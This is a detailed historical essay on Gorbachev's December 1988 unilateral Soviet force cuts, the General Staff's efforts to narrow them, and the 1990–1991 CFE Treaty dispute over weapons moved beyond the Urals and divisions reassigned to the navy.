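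*Gorbachev discusses De-Militarization* (Chernyaev, 1987) contains notes from that Politburo session, held on 8 May 1987. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had told Gorbachev that the West feared a country that had invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and he thought many people in the West shared that fear. He saw no reason to insist on keeping 27,000 tanks and almost 3.5 million soldiers in Europe. "We are stealing everything from the people," he said, and he accused the West of trying to exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race. He added that the leadership had overlooked the question of how much military force was sufficient.

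The choice between parity and sufficiency affected who could take part in the argument. Under parity, the army had to match whatever the other side added, and the General Staff did the counting. Civilians could argue about sufficiency, which required only enough forces to repel an attack, because that amount depended partly on how likely an attack was. But Gorbachev did not yet disagree with his generals about method. He did not want to rush or appear to retreat, and he planned to put his proposals to the West in negotiations.

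On 28 and 29 May 1987 the leaders of the Warsaw Pact met in Berlin and adopted a public statement of their military doctrine, which East Germany sent to the United Nations in a *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (1987). Soviet officers now professed a defensive doctrine, but few changed their plans. A year later Georgy Shakhnazarov, a Gorbachev aide, read a report in which Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Pact's commander, claimed that the danger of war in Europe would grow despite the INF Treaty. Kulikov wanted larger stocks of fuel and ammunition in Hungary and Bulgaria, more airstrips and more assault units. In *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov's Report* (1988), Shakhnazarov told Gorbachev that a real rethinking of strategy had not begun, that nearly every Eastern European economy was close to crisis, and that nuclear weapons already protected the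 bloc from direct attack. Gorbachev wrote on the memo that Yazov had received instructions. Yazov later denied that the alliance had ever adopted a new doctrine.

The officers had their own reasons for keeping their forces. General Makhmut Gareyev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, argued in October 1988 that NATO was stronger in strike aircraft and at sea, so it would be unfair to remove the Soviet advantage in tanks while the West kept its advantages. NATO denied that it was ahead in strike aircraft. General Vladimir Lobov, another deputy chief, complained that the West had given nothing in return when Leonid Brezhnev withdrew 20,000 men and 1,000 tanks from East Germany in 1980. American officials remembered that withdrawal as a sham because the Soviet army later replaced what it had withdrawn.

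Gelman, who studied the dispute at the time for the American research organisation RAND, found the high command less united than these statements suggest. Some officers worried that Western technology was overtaking them and saw a smaller army as a way to pay for modern weapons. Others expected to lose their tanks and never receive the new equipment. Gorbachev's reforms were supposed to create a more advanced civilian industry that would eventually serve the army too, but as the economy worsened, that benefit grew more distant and the army had to give up more.

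### Tretyak's warning

Civilians made the first public call for unilateral cuts. In October 1987 Vitaly Zhurkin, an academic analyst, and two colleagues cited Khrushchev's troop cuts as an example to follow. They argued that Khrushchev had combined his reductions with a peace offensive that made it politically impossible for the West to exploit them. They thought a similar gesture might lead Western governments to make their own cuts.

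General Ivan Tretyak, the deputy minister who called Khrushchev's cuts a terrible blow, commanded the Air Defence Forces. He replied in February 1988, demanding that the leadership consider any change in the army "a thousand times" before deciding on it. Gelman infers that Tretyak was really addressing the Defence Council, whose members, Gelman believes, had already begun to discuss reductions. Gorbachev partly supported this in July 1989, when he told the Supreme Soviet that "the Marshals" had asked him to bear in mind that he and the Defence Council were moving too sharply. Officials removed the remark from the published text. Tretyak also had a direct interest in any reductions, since his service later lost 50,000 men.

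### Shevardnadze against the General Staff

In late July 1988 Shevardnadze called much of the country's security elite to a conference at the Foreign Ministry and attacked the way the Soviet Union made military decisions. He said his ministry should check every major defence innovation against treaties and declared policy. He also wanted elected bodies to control weapons programmes, military budgets and any use of force abroad. His example of what the existing system produced was chemical weapons, which the Soviet Union had spent fifteen years and an enormous sum building up, although geography made them more dangerous to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Parity had been based on the idea that the country could be as strong as any coalition against it, and he called that idea "absolutely untenable".

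His ministry's journal, *International Affairs*, continued to publish criticism of military policy through the autumn. Vitaly Shlykov wrote that Soviet military thinking had relied too much on tanks since the Second World War, and proposed that both sides eliminate theirs. Andrei Kozyrev, a ministry official, asked why the Soviet Union should wait to act rationally until its rivals did. In October the Politburo also publicly rebuked the Defence Ministry for poor discipline, including older conscripts bullying and beating younger ones.

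Gelman believes that the leadership had already decided in principle on some unilateral cuts before this campaign began, and that people were still fighting over their size. Akhromeyev later said that the General Staff had begun preparing a cut of 500,000 men that summer. In mid-July the Warsaw Pact had accepted that whichever side had more of a weapon should give up more of it. If the principle was settled, Shevardnadze's larger aim was to break the officers' control over defence policy, and he made limited progress towards it. In June 1989 the new Supreme Soviet acquired a committee on defence and state security, but several deputies complained that arms industry managers and military and KGB officers dominated it. By the end of that year the Foreign Ministry still had no power to check military programmes.

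### The deficit and the empty shops

In 1988 Soviet shops were short of consumer goods, which the leaders feared could cause political trouble, and the state was running a large and growing budget deficit. They needed money to ease the shortages, and cutting the army was an obvious way to find it. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the premier, later admitted that the five-year plan begun in 1986 had made defence spending grow faster than national income. Gorbachev privately told colleagues that it had grown twice as fast. In 1989 he claimed to have frozen military spending for the previous two years, but American intelligence estimated that it had risen by about 3 per cent in 1988.

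A negotiated agreement would also have saved money, but it would have taken years. East-West talks on conventional forces had not yet begun, and NATO would offer little that the General Staff considered worth having as long as the Soviet side defended its existing advantage. The Los Angeles Times commentary *At the Turning Point on Conventional Arms* also points to the Politburo, where Gorbachev had weakened Ligachev, his main conservative rival, in September. This made it easier to override the military. Earlier, in the summer, Washington had good reason to expect a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary, but military opposition had apparently persuaded Gorbachev to postpone it.

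Gorbachev also had a diplomatic reason to act before the end of the year. He had hoped to sign a treaty on strategic weapons with Reagan, but by the summer he could see that it would have to wait for the next president. In June Georgy Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, suggested that a unilateral step, such as a large cut in tanks, might impress European opinion and speed up progress with the new administration. Gelman treats such diplomatic gains as a useful by-product and the economy as the main cause, and Gorbachev ranked them in the same order when he put the case to the Politburo.

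### The decision of November 1988

On 31 October Gorbachev tried out his ideas on Shevardnadze, Yakovlev, Dobrynin, Dobrynin's deputy Valentin Falin, and Chernyaev. No military officer attended. He wanted a speech that would undo Winston Churchill's 1946 speech at Fulton, Missouri, about an "iron curtain" across Europe.

Three days later, Gorbachev raised the subject with the full Politburo after it had finished its planned agenda. Chernyaev's diary, published in part by the National Security Archive (1988), describes him as clearly nervous. He began by saying that members of the party's youth league had asked him why the country needed such a large army. The Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States, he said, and if the figures became public, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell". He added that the army took the best scientists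 and factories, and that someone had even proposed conscripting boys at 17. He said nobody would believe that Soviet doctrine was defensive while a powerful tank force with river-bridging units stood in East Germany. He also warned that if Soviet troops did not leave Hungary by choice now, they might be driven out later.

Ryzhkov, speaking tensely, said that without such a cut the next five-year plan would fail and no government could raise living standards. Gorbachev agreed that the reforms could not succeed without the cut and said this mattered more than the impression it would make abroad. Yazov promised proposals by 9 November. The others nodded, and nobody objected. But Gorbachev had given no figures, and he made clear only at the end that the reductions would be unilateral.

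The Archive's editors think Gorbachev wanted the conservatives to feel included while he kept the scale of the cuts from them. The National Security Archive (2018) goes further and describes the military as having had no part in the real decision, which is probably too strong. The Defence Council took a decision on 9 November, and Yazov later cited it as the basis for his withdrawal plans. In December Gorbachev recalled that the council and the Politburo had both discussed a figure of half a million. Together with Akhromeyev's account of the work done over the summer, this suggests that the senior officers knew roughly what was coming. Gorbachev had sprung the loss of the Oka on them, but he took this cut through the regular institutions. Even so, he gave Yazov only six days to prepare and asked the Politburo to agree before it had seen a plan.

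### The speech at the United Nations

Gorbachev announced the cuts in New York on 7 December and promised to complete them within two years.

| | Total cut | Part to come from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 500,000, from the armed forces as a whole | 50,000 |
| Tanks | 10,000, from Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union | 5,000 |
| Artillery systems | 8,500, from the same area as the tanks | No figure given |
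| Combat aircraft | 800, from the same area | No figure given |

The tanks leaving Eastern Europe included those of six tank divisions, which Gorbachev said he would withdraw and disband. Specialised units for airborne assault and for crossing rivers under fire would leave with them. The cut of 500,000 troops was about a tenth of the armed forces, depending on who counted as a soldier. Gorbachev also planned to remove another 100,000 men from the construction troops. Shevardnadze wanted to announce a cut of 600,000, but Gorbachev refused because he expected foreigners to argue over whether construction troops were soldiers.

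The offer surprised Washington. Two weeks earlier, American intelligence agencies had jointly predicted that Moscow would prefer mutual reductions with NATO and that any unilateral gesture would be small. A retired NATO commander, General Andrew Goodpaster, called the speech the most significant step since the alliance was founded. President-elect George Bush asked for time to review the issues, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetoric.

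American conservatives argued that Gorbachev had no choice, which was a better argument than Scowcroft's. Gorbachev told the Politburo that there was "some grain of realism" in it. A hostile leader in the same economic crisis might also have dismissed half a million men, so the withdrawals from Eastern Europe were better evidence of peaceful intentions than the size of the cut. A leader who still hoped to attack could have saved the same money by cutting garrisons in Siberia, and would have kept his forward tanks and river-crossing units until last.

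### Why Akhromeyev left

On the day of the speech, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, confirmed that Akhromeyev had resigned as chief of the General Staff. According to the Deseret News, Gerasimov attributed the resignation to poor health and said the marshal, who was 65, supported the speech's proposals. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, repeated a week later that the reason was "purely his health". Akhromeyev would become one of Gorbachev's principal military advisers.

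Many people at the time suspected that Akhromeyev had resigned in protest, and his earlier statements gave them grounds. When asked about unilateral cuts during a visit to the United States that summer, he replied, "Why should we do it unilaterally?" On 6 December, the day before the speech, a Bulgarian military newspaper published his warning that the West was trying to lure the Soviet Union into one-sided steps that would weaken it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Young General to Head Soviet Armed Forces*. *For Soviet Marshals, a Season of Setbacks*, a commentary in the same newspaper, described a falling-out over the cuts as the most likely explanation but acknowledged that no outsider knew the reason.

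The dates suggest that Akhromeyev did not resign in sudden protest. Published biographies of his successor, Colonel General Mikhail Moiseyev, date the appointment to 2 or 4 December, whereas *Red Star* announced it on the 15th. If the earlier dates are right, Gorbachev had chosen a replacement before he spoke in New York, so Akhromeyev cannot have resigned on hearing the announcement. He could still have opposed the cuts, since the Defence Council had decided on them almost a month before. Gelman adds that people had for some time expected him to retire on health grounds.

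Akhromeyev's later conduct also fits a planned move better than a protest. He took the advisory post and continued to represent Soviet policy abroad, including in July 1989, when he answered questions about the Soviet military budget before the US House Armed Services Committee. An officer who had resigned over the cuts might have accepted the job out of loyalty to the state, but he would have been an odd choice for Gorbachev, who needed a reliable advocate.

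Most likely, Akhromeyev was tired or ill, had arranged to leave, and also disliked giving up half a million men with nothing in return. He had privately admitted that he could not get the General Staff to support conventional cuts and a defensive reorganisation, which may have made both him and Gorbachev readier to part. Gelman believes the leadership timed the news to make the resignation look like a result of the cuts, and cites a January 1989 interview in which Akhromeyev resented how it had been presented. The claim about timing is doubtful, because two official spokesmen denied any connection between the resignation and the cuts, but Akhromeyev's resentment matters more. Gorbachev kept the marshal's services but lost a chief of staff whom other officers respected and who could persuade them to accept an unwelcome policy.

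Moiseyev was 49 and too young to have fought in the Second World War. He had commanded the Far East Military District, where he had earlier been Yazov's chief of staff, and he was promoted over scores of more senior officers. Kulikov lost command of the Warsaw Pact at the end of the year. Lobov had asked in August why Moscow should repeat the gesture of 1980. He praised the cut in a newspaper within days of the speech, but he still had to leave the General Staff for a lesser post as the Pact's chief of staff. The issue of *Red Star* that announced Moiseyev's appointment also carried letters from career officers who feared for the country's security and their own futures. In one, a retired major general wrote that Khrushchev's cuts had been a disaster for many people.

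### The argument over a "defensive" structure

The Politburo met on 27 and 28 December to decide how to carry out what Gorbachev had promised. The Foreign Ministry had drafted a resolution, and Shevardnadze went through the Defence Ministry's proposed amendments one by one. His objections and Yazov's replies appear in the *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988).

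Gorbachev had told the United Nations that the forces left in Eastern Europe would have a different and unequivocally defensive structure. In its most important amendment, the Defence Ministry wrote instead that they would adopt a more defensive posture. Outsiders can check a division's structure by counting its tanks, guns and bridging equipment, whereas an army can claim a more defensive posture after changing its exercises or manuals. Shevardnadze said that the difference in terms concealed different ways of carrying out the speech, and that foreigners would catch the Soviet Union out on every detail.

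The other main dispute was over publicity. Shevardnadze wanted to agree a timetable for the withdrawals with the allies and then publish it. The Defence Ministry offered only "permissible" openness, and only for the troops leaving allied countries, so the much larger reductions at home would not be made public. It also wanted to tell the Supreme Soviet only the general direction of military policy, not the actual plans. Shevardnadze asked how deputies could approve a defence budget without knowing what it paid for. Yazov answered that the Defence Council had to consider such matters first, that "not everybody should know everything", and that the Americans had secrets too.

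Gorbachev gave Shevardnadze less help than the foreign minister might have expected. He called the quarrel over the Supreme Soviet a misunderstanding and agreed that the American president settled some matters without Congress. He also did not yet want the public, or even the party, to know how much of the national income went to defence. If people found out, he said, they would call his proposal rubbish and demand that he cut military spending by three-quarters. The meeting ended without a ruling on the disputed wording, and Gorbachev told both ministers to finish the resolution with Zaikov, Yakovlev and one other official.

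Yazov assured his colleagues that the whole army regarded the cuts with understanding. He reported that fourteen people had spoken at a party conference of the Soviet forces in Germany and all had approved. Gorbachev seems not to have relied on this assurance. Before closing the discussion, he warned that younger officers must not start to wonder whether a military career was still worthwhile, and he said the country also needed the army to keep order at home.

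### How the military narrowed the cut

Yazov had told the Politburo his plan for the six tank divisions, and the plan shows how officers could keep a promise while reducing its effect. Besides its tank regiments, each division had a motorised rifle regiment (infantry in armoured vehicles). Instead of taking this regiment home, each division left it with a division that was staying and took one of that division's tank regiments. The army thus removed more tanks than it would have by withdrawing the divisions intact, while keeping more of its other forces.

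Under the reorganisation, each of the 24 divisions that remained in Eastern Europe gave up a tank regiment and received an infantry regiment. By one Western estimate, the number of tanks fell from 270 to 160 in a motorised rifle division and from 328 to 260 in a tank division. Gelman judged that the withdrawal would greatly reduce the Soviet ability to attack at short notice. But the new arrangement also required almost 2,000 additional infantry fighting vehicles from the Soviet Union. In August 1989 Soviet officers acknowledged to Western journalists that the departing divisions were leaving some artillery, anti-tank weapons, and maintenance and medical units with the divisions that stayed.

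Soviet generals gave conflicting accounts of whether the remaining forces would have more guns or fewer. Moiseyev stated in February 1989 that divisions would lose 30 to 35 per cent of their artillery. A month later the commander in East Germany, General Boris Snetkov, spoke of an increased number of guns. Artillery can break up an attack, but Soviet planners had also relied on it to open gaps in an enemy's line for the tanks. A cut in tanks alone was therefore weak evidence of the defensive structure Gorbachev had promised.

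Delay also helped the officers. Yazov had told the Politburo in December that his ministry had already worked out the withdrawal plans and would remove three divisions in each of the next two years. In February a first deputy chief of the General Staff said the schedule existed "only in a general form". He did not report it complete until mid-May, though Shevardnadze had asked for it by the beginning of the year. Moiseyev admitted that some of the military's research organisations had stalled on planning for defensive operations.

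None of this was disobedience. Yazov described the exchange of regiments to the Politburo, and the minutes record no objection. Because the General Staff controlled the military details, he could present a worked-out scheme, while Shevardnadze could only criticise its wording.

In January 1989 Gorbachev promised to cut military spending by 14.2 per cent and weapons purchases by 19.5 per cent by 1991, although the budget was to fall by only 1.5 per cent in the first year. In May he published a total budget of 77.3 billion rubles, or about 9 per cent of national output as Washington measured it. American intelligence put the real burden at 15 to 17 per cent. The figures differed partly because the Defence Ministry bought weapons at artificially low prices. Yazov boasted that a T-80 tank cost a quarter as much as its West German equivalent. The state covered the losses of factories and their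 suppliers with loans that they seldom repaid and that did not count as military spending. A 14.2 per cent cut came to about 11 billion rubles on the published budget, but would have come to something like 18 to 21 billion on the American estimate.

Gorbachev overruled the officers when he wanted to. In July 1989 he ordered the early release of 176,000 conscripted students over Yazov's public protests. Yazov said many served as junior officers or skilled specialists, and that more than 700 tanks and 900 infantry fighting vehicles abroad would have no crews. Gorbachev also announced that he had abolished 101 "so-called divisions", which he described as feeding troughs. These were probably skeleton units, with a small staff and a plan to fill them in wartime. Decisions like these left the army weaker than the General Staff had intended and upset its plan to make up for lost numbers with better-prepared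 divisions.

By the end of 1989 the army was withdrawing the six divisions and their tanks. The General Staff had cut a fifth of its personnel, and two military districts had been merged into others. So the army was carrying out the main visible parts of the promise, the cuts in tanks and manpower, while its leaders had kept most of their freedom over artillery, infantry and the published budget. But communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet soldiers still there could no longer be sure of the support of the countries around them.

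### What the cut cost Gorbachev

Tretyak made the only open challenge. In April 1989 he complained on Moscow radio that he was losing 50,000 men from a purely defensive service, two years after Rust had flown through a gap in its defenses. This broke party discipline, and his deputy contradicted him on the air the next day. But Tretyak kept his command, whereas Gorbachev had removed Sokolov within weeks of Sokolov's protest over the Oka. Gorbachev either felt less threatened by an angry general now or was less willing to carry out another purge.

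The officers also began to find civilian allies. In the spring of 1989 the Central Committee's Secretariat, the party's administrative leadership, passed a resolution backing them against demands for a smaller, professional army. One of their supporters, the former KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, lost his place in the leadership later that year, but Gelman thought the Politburo remained divided over the treatment of the military. Civilian support for the officers was a more serious danger than Tretyak's outbursts because the civilians in the leadership had votes.

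Gorbachev offered the objectors little compensation. Before the speech, Chernyaev had advised him to present the cuts in a way that involved the military, and to prepare for the many officers who would have to retire early or live in temporary housing, but he never fully followed this advice. Zamascikov (1990), in *Changes in the Soviet Military Leadership Since 1987*, judged that civilian control over the armed forces was growing, but warned that poor economic performance might push the high command to join Gorbachev's political opposition. The National Security Archive links the neglected advice to the coup of August 1991. That overstates the importance of the 1988 cut, which brought home only 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe. Far more returned after the communist governments there had fallen, when the Soviet Union had even less money to house them.

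## The CFE Treaty and the divisions moved to the navy, 1990–1991

Gorbachev's cut of December 1988 was voluntary, and a later leader could have sent the tanks back. The CFE Treaty made a much larger reduction binding. Talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 countries signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. By then the Soviet military had moved tens of thousands of weapons to places where the treaty did not apply. It had also reassigned three army divisions to the navy, claiming that the treaty did not cover naval forces. The dispute over those divisions held up ratification until June 1991.

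### Equal ceilings and unequal cuts

The treaty covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. It put the signatories into two groups, the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, and set the same ceilings for both. Under a "sufficiency rule", no country could hold more than about a third of the weapons allowed in the whole area. Only the Soviet Union had forces large enough for this rule to matter. When the Pact's members divided their ceilings among themselves on 3 November 1990, the Soviet Union accepted slightly lower limits on tanks and artillery than the rule required. *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report for the American ratification vote, lists the resulting limits.

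| | Ceiling for each group | Limit for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Equal ceilings require far larger cuts from the side that starts with more weapons. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 141,780 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in the area the treaty covered, and the treaty would leave it with 46,325, about a third. NATO had to remove about 12,000, of which some 10,000 were East German weapons that had passed to the united Germany. The United States could give its surplus to allies and destroy nothing. According to the committee's account of the negotiations, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, the Soviet Union alone had once held about twice as many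 of the limited weapons as NATO. Under the treaty it would have about 70% as many.

Soviet negotiators did obtain some changes. NATO had first proposed ceilings of 16,500 artillery pieces and 28,000 armoured vehicles, and had wanted to leave out aircraft and helicopters. It agreed to higher ceilings and to limits on both. Moscow also secured a German promise to limit the united country's forces to 370,000 men. These gains did little to change the balance. General Colin Powell, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate committee that the West had achieved more than it originally sought.

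### What the officers objected to

The General Staff's archives are closed, so historians have to infer its case from what Soviet negotiators demanded and what American officials heard. The officers disliked the size of the Soviet cuts, but they could not easily attack the principle of equality, because the Warsaw Pact had accepted in July 1988 that the stronger side should give up more, and Shevardnadze himself had proposed in March 1989 that both alliances reduce to a common level. They had a better argument about which weapons the two sides should equalise.

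NATO was far stronger at sea, and the mandate for the talks left out navies. Shevardnadze argued in Vienna that naval forces affected the military balance in Europe, as General Gareyev had argued in 1988. The Soviet side wanted to limit the aircraft on NATO's carriers, which it considered equivalent to its own land-based naval aircraft. NATO refused because it did not want even an indirect commitment to naval arms control. In October 1990 Moscow dropped the demand in exchange for a separate pledge that neither group would keep more than 430 land-based naval aircraft, with no more than 400 in any one country. The pledge was meant to stop the Soviet Union from reassigning aircraft from its air force to its navy, a manoeuvre the Soviet military was about to use with tanks.

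The officers also objected that the eastern group was no longer an alliance. A ceiling of 20,000 tanks for each group made military sense if six eastern armies would fight together. By the summer of 1990 East Germany was about to join the West, and the other members wanted Soviet troops to leave. The Soviet Union would be allowed 13,150 tanks against NATO's 20,000, and the remaining 6,850 on the eastern side would belong to countries that might stay neutral or fight against it. Moscow therefore asked for a national share of "at least" 40 per cent of all the weapons allowed in Europe, which would have meant 16,000 tanks. The Eastern European governments joined NATO in refusing, because a larger Soviet share meant a smaller one for them. Moscow settled for an average of slightly less than 34 per cent.

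The arithmetic behind this objection was correct, but the objection was a weaker argument for rejecting the treaty. The Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe anyway, under separate agreements with the governments there. Without the treaty, it would have faced the same NATO countries with no limit on their weapons.

### Moving weapons beyond the Urals

Nothing prevented the Soviet military from moving weapons out of the treaty area before the signing. Between about January 1989 and November 1990 it sent 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, by the Soviet government's own count. The military stored 36,500 of them and gave the other 20,800 to units there. Richard Kerr, the acting director of the CIA, compared the move to the "Oklahoma land rush", according to the later chapters of the Senate report, published online by the Federation of American Scientists.

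The official American history of the treaty's implementation compares Soviet holdings in the treaty area on three dates. The table below corrects several errors in the printed version. The original gives the fall in armoured vehicles as 27,452 and the total fall as 76,910, both 1,000 too low, and the total for August 1990 as 78,518, when the figures add up to 75,518.

| | 1 July 1988 | 1 August 1990 | 18 November 1990 | Fall since 1988 |
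|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 20,886 (50%) |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 28,452 (49%) |
| Artillery pieces | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 28,572 (67%) |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 77,910 (55%) |

Some of the weapons never went east, although the history labels the whole decline as transfers. Soviet officials said they had destroyed or exported 10,900 weapons and converted 8,900 armoured carriers into a type the treaty did not limit. The November figures also exclude the weapons of units the military had assigned to the navy and other services. The count fell by nearly 12,000 weapons in the last three and a half months before the signing.

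The military had legitimate reasons to move much of this equipment. Gorbachev had promised large withdrawals in 1988, and the new Eastern European governments were demanding more. Soviet officials also said they had too little storage space west of the Urals, too few new weapons for the units in Asia, and too few plants to destroy so much equipment on the treaty's schedule. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted that the withdrawals explained part of the movement but concluded that the military also wanted to avoid destroying the weapons. The storage figures support this. The army stored 23,400 of the 25,000 artillery pieces it moved, although it could have scrapped the oldest ones if its only problem had been a lack of space.

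The transfers greatly reduced the number of weapons the Soviet Union would have to destroy under the treaty. American officials had predicted in 1990 that it would be about 100,000, but it fell to about 23,000. The transfers were legal, and Moscow did not hide them. General Moiseyev described many of them at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and Shevardnadze sent Baker detailed figures on 13 October.

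Soviet diplomats still seem to have known less than the officers. On 3 October Shevardnadze told reporters in New York that about 76,000 ground weapons would remain in the treaty area at the end of the year. The Soviet Union eventually acknowledged that it had had about 68,000 there when the treaty was signed, including those it had assigned to the navy. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator in Vienna, told colleagues in October that his country would declare 1,600 units and sites open to routine inspection. It declared fewer than 1,000, according to an earlier chapter of the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Other countries could inspect a fifth of the declared units and sites in the first four months, so the lower figure meant more than 100 fewer inspections. The army may have moved faster than planned, but the diplomats had evidently made public statements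 based on outdated information, as they may also have done about the Oka's range.

In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy 14,500 of the weapons it had moved, about a quarter, and not to turn the rest into a strategic reserve. The promise was political and had no legal force. Russia inherited it and missed the deadline at the end of 1995, citing the expense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, another part of the official history, records General Dmitri Kharchenko's assurance that the weapons the officers had kept out of the treaty were no danger, because weather and neglect had made them useless.

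### Three divisions join the navy

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged books listing their countries' units and weapons. The Soviet books showed that the high command had transferred three motorised rifle divisions, with their tanks and artillery, to the navy. It had enlarged the naval infantry and created a new branch, the coastal defence forces. It also declined to count armoured vehicles that guarded the bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based nuclear missiles, and a few that belonged to civil defence.

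| | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Both naval branches | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 | 3,738 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All disputed weapons | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

Sources give different totals partly because the dispute narrowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American legal commentary, says the original Soviet data left out more than 6,000 weapons, including some belonging to internal security troops and to DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training. In February 1991 the Soviet side agreed to count DOSAAF's weapons and the security troops' tanks and artillery, which left the 5,457 still in dispute. Many accounts mention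 only the 3,738 naval weapons because these caused the most serious argument. One chapter of the official history gives the rocket forces 1,791 vehicles, while the legal settlement gives 1,701. The Senate report's total of 3,462 armoured vehicles apparently counts civil defence's 18 twice.

The Soviets argued that naval forces were outside the treaty, so weapons belonging to the navy were outside it too. The argument had some basis, because the negotiators had excluded navies at NATO's insistence and agreed that other countries could not routinely inspect the naval infantry. But Article III counted every weapon of a type the treaty limited, apart from listed exceptions such as equipment awaiting export or kept for research, and naval units were not on the list. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, including the Soviet Union's former allies.

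The 3,738 naval weapons had little military significance. They were about 8 per cent of the ground weapons the treaty allowed the Soviet Union, and less than 7 per cent of the number it had moved beyond the Urals. Western governments reacted more strongly to them because they remained in Europe and because the claim that they were exempt could be reused. If a signatory could exempt one division by transferring it to another service, it could exempt others the same way, and the ceilings would no longer limit its forces.

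### From Yazov's refusal to the June settlement

In early December 1990 James Woolsey, the American negotiator for the treaty, flew to Moscow with a small team to meet Yazov, Moiseyev and other senior officers. Shevardnadze, who resigned later that month, was not there. Yazov refused to change the data. He suggested that the naval weapons might belong in a future treaty on naval forces, but said the Soviet Union did not have to count them under this one. Woolsey answered that the United States would accept this "over my dead body!"

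Further talks in Houston and Brussels made no progress. On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted its corrected data, still without the naval weapons, and Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The other signatories also delayed ratification.

During the same winter, American officials grew less suspicious that the Soviets had left weapons out of their data. They had at first told Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 weapons might be missing. According to the official history, intelligence agencies had reduced that estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000 by January, and the declared totals matched what Shevardnadze had told Baker in October. Intelligence officials later confirmed about 800 undeclared ground weapons in the treaty area. Most of the apparent gap was therefore equipment the Soviet military had legally moved, and the resubordinated divisions became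 the main obstacle.

The Soviet side softened its position in stages. By February it had offered not to repeat the manoeuvre if it could keep the three divisions out of the count. In March it offered to count half of the roughly 5,000 disputed weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*. The Americans rejected both offers. When Bessmertnykh, now foreign minister, asked Baker to reconsider that month, Baker replied that 22 countries had signed "and only one has changed the rules". A letter from Bush to Gorbachev and another meeting between the foreign ministers in April also failed to settle the dispute.

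In late May Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with new proposals. The Soviet Union would count all the naval weapons against the treaty's limits but leave them with the navy. It would keep the rocket forces' vehicles outside those limits but have no more than 1,701 of them. American experts accepted the exception for the rocket forces partly because those vehicles helped to guard nuclear weapons in an increasingly unstable country. According to the White House's *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting* (1991), Moiseyev met Bush for about fifteen minutes on 21 May, and Bush repeated the Western position.

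Stanislav Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, later gave a more dramatic version in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. He wrote that Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev not to come home without a solution, while Yazov told him, in effect, that he would agree to disarm the divisions only over his dead body. The order is plausible, since the Soviet position did change abruptly. The rest of the account calls for caution. Lunev attributes to Yazov almost the same phrase that the official history attributes to Woolsey six months earlier. He also claims that an American officer advised Moiseyev to move the divisions to the interior ministry, where they would be exempt. That would not have exempted most of their heavy weapons, because the exemption for internal security forces did not include tanks or artillery.

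Baker and Bessmertnykh completed the agreement in Lisbon on 1 June, and the 22 signatories accepted it in Vienna on 14 June. (The official history places the conference in The Hague on 18 June, but the legal commentary and the Senate report agree on Vienna.) The Soviet Union pledged to remove another 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces from its forces in the treaty area, to make up for those in the naval branches. It would modify 753 of the armoured vehicles into a type the treaty did not limit, mainly by replacing the seats on one side with ammunition racks. Of the remaining 2,985 weapons, it would destroy or convert half in the treaty area and withdraw the rest beyond the Urals, where it would destroy an equal number. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks is 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and rounded the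 figure up to 467.

Neither side had to admit that it had misread Article III. The Soviet government accepted its new obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", in a separate statement that was as binding as the treaty itself. The navy kept the divisions, and foreign inspectors could visit them only under a special procedure that allowed the host country to refuse. But the officers lost the extra weapons that the transfer to the navy was meant to protect.

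### Evasion, bargaining or sabotage

American officials disagreed about what the Soviet military wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger* reported that Pentagon officials tended to see "plain old chiseling" by officers who had gained influence as Gorbachev's domestic policy hardened. A State Department expert thought the General Staff wanted to remind the West of its own insistence on excluding navies, and to include navies in the next negotiation. He added that the army now had to defend the country without the Warsaw Pact as a buffer and wanted to keep as many weapons in Europe as it could.

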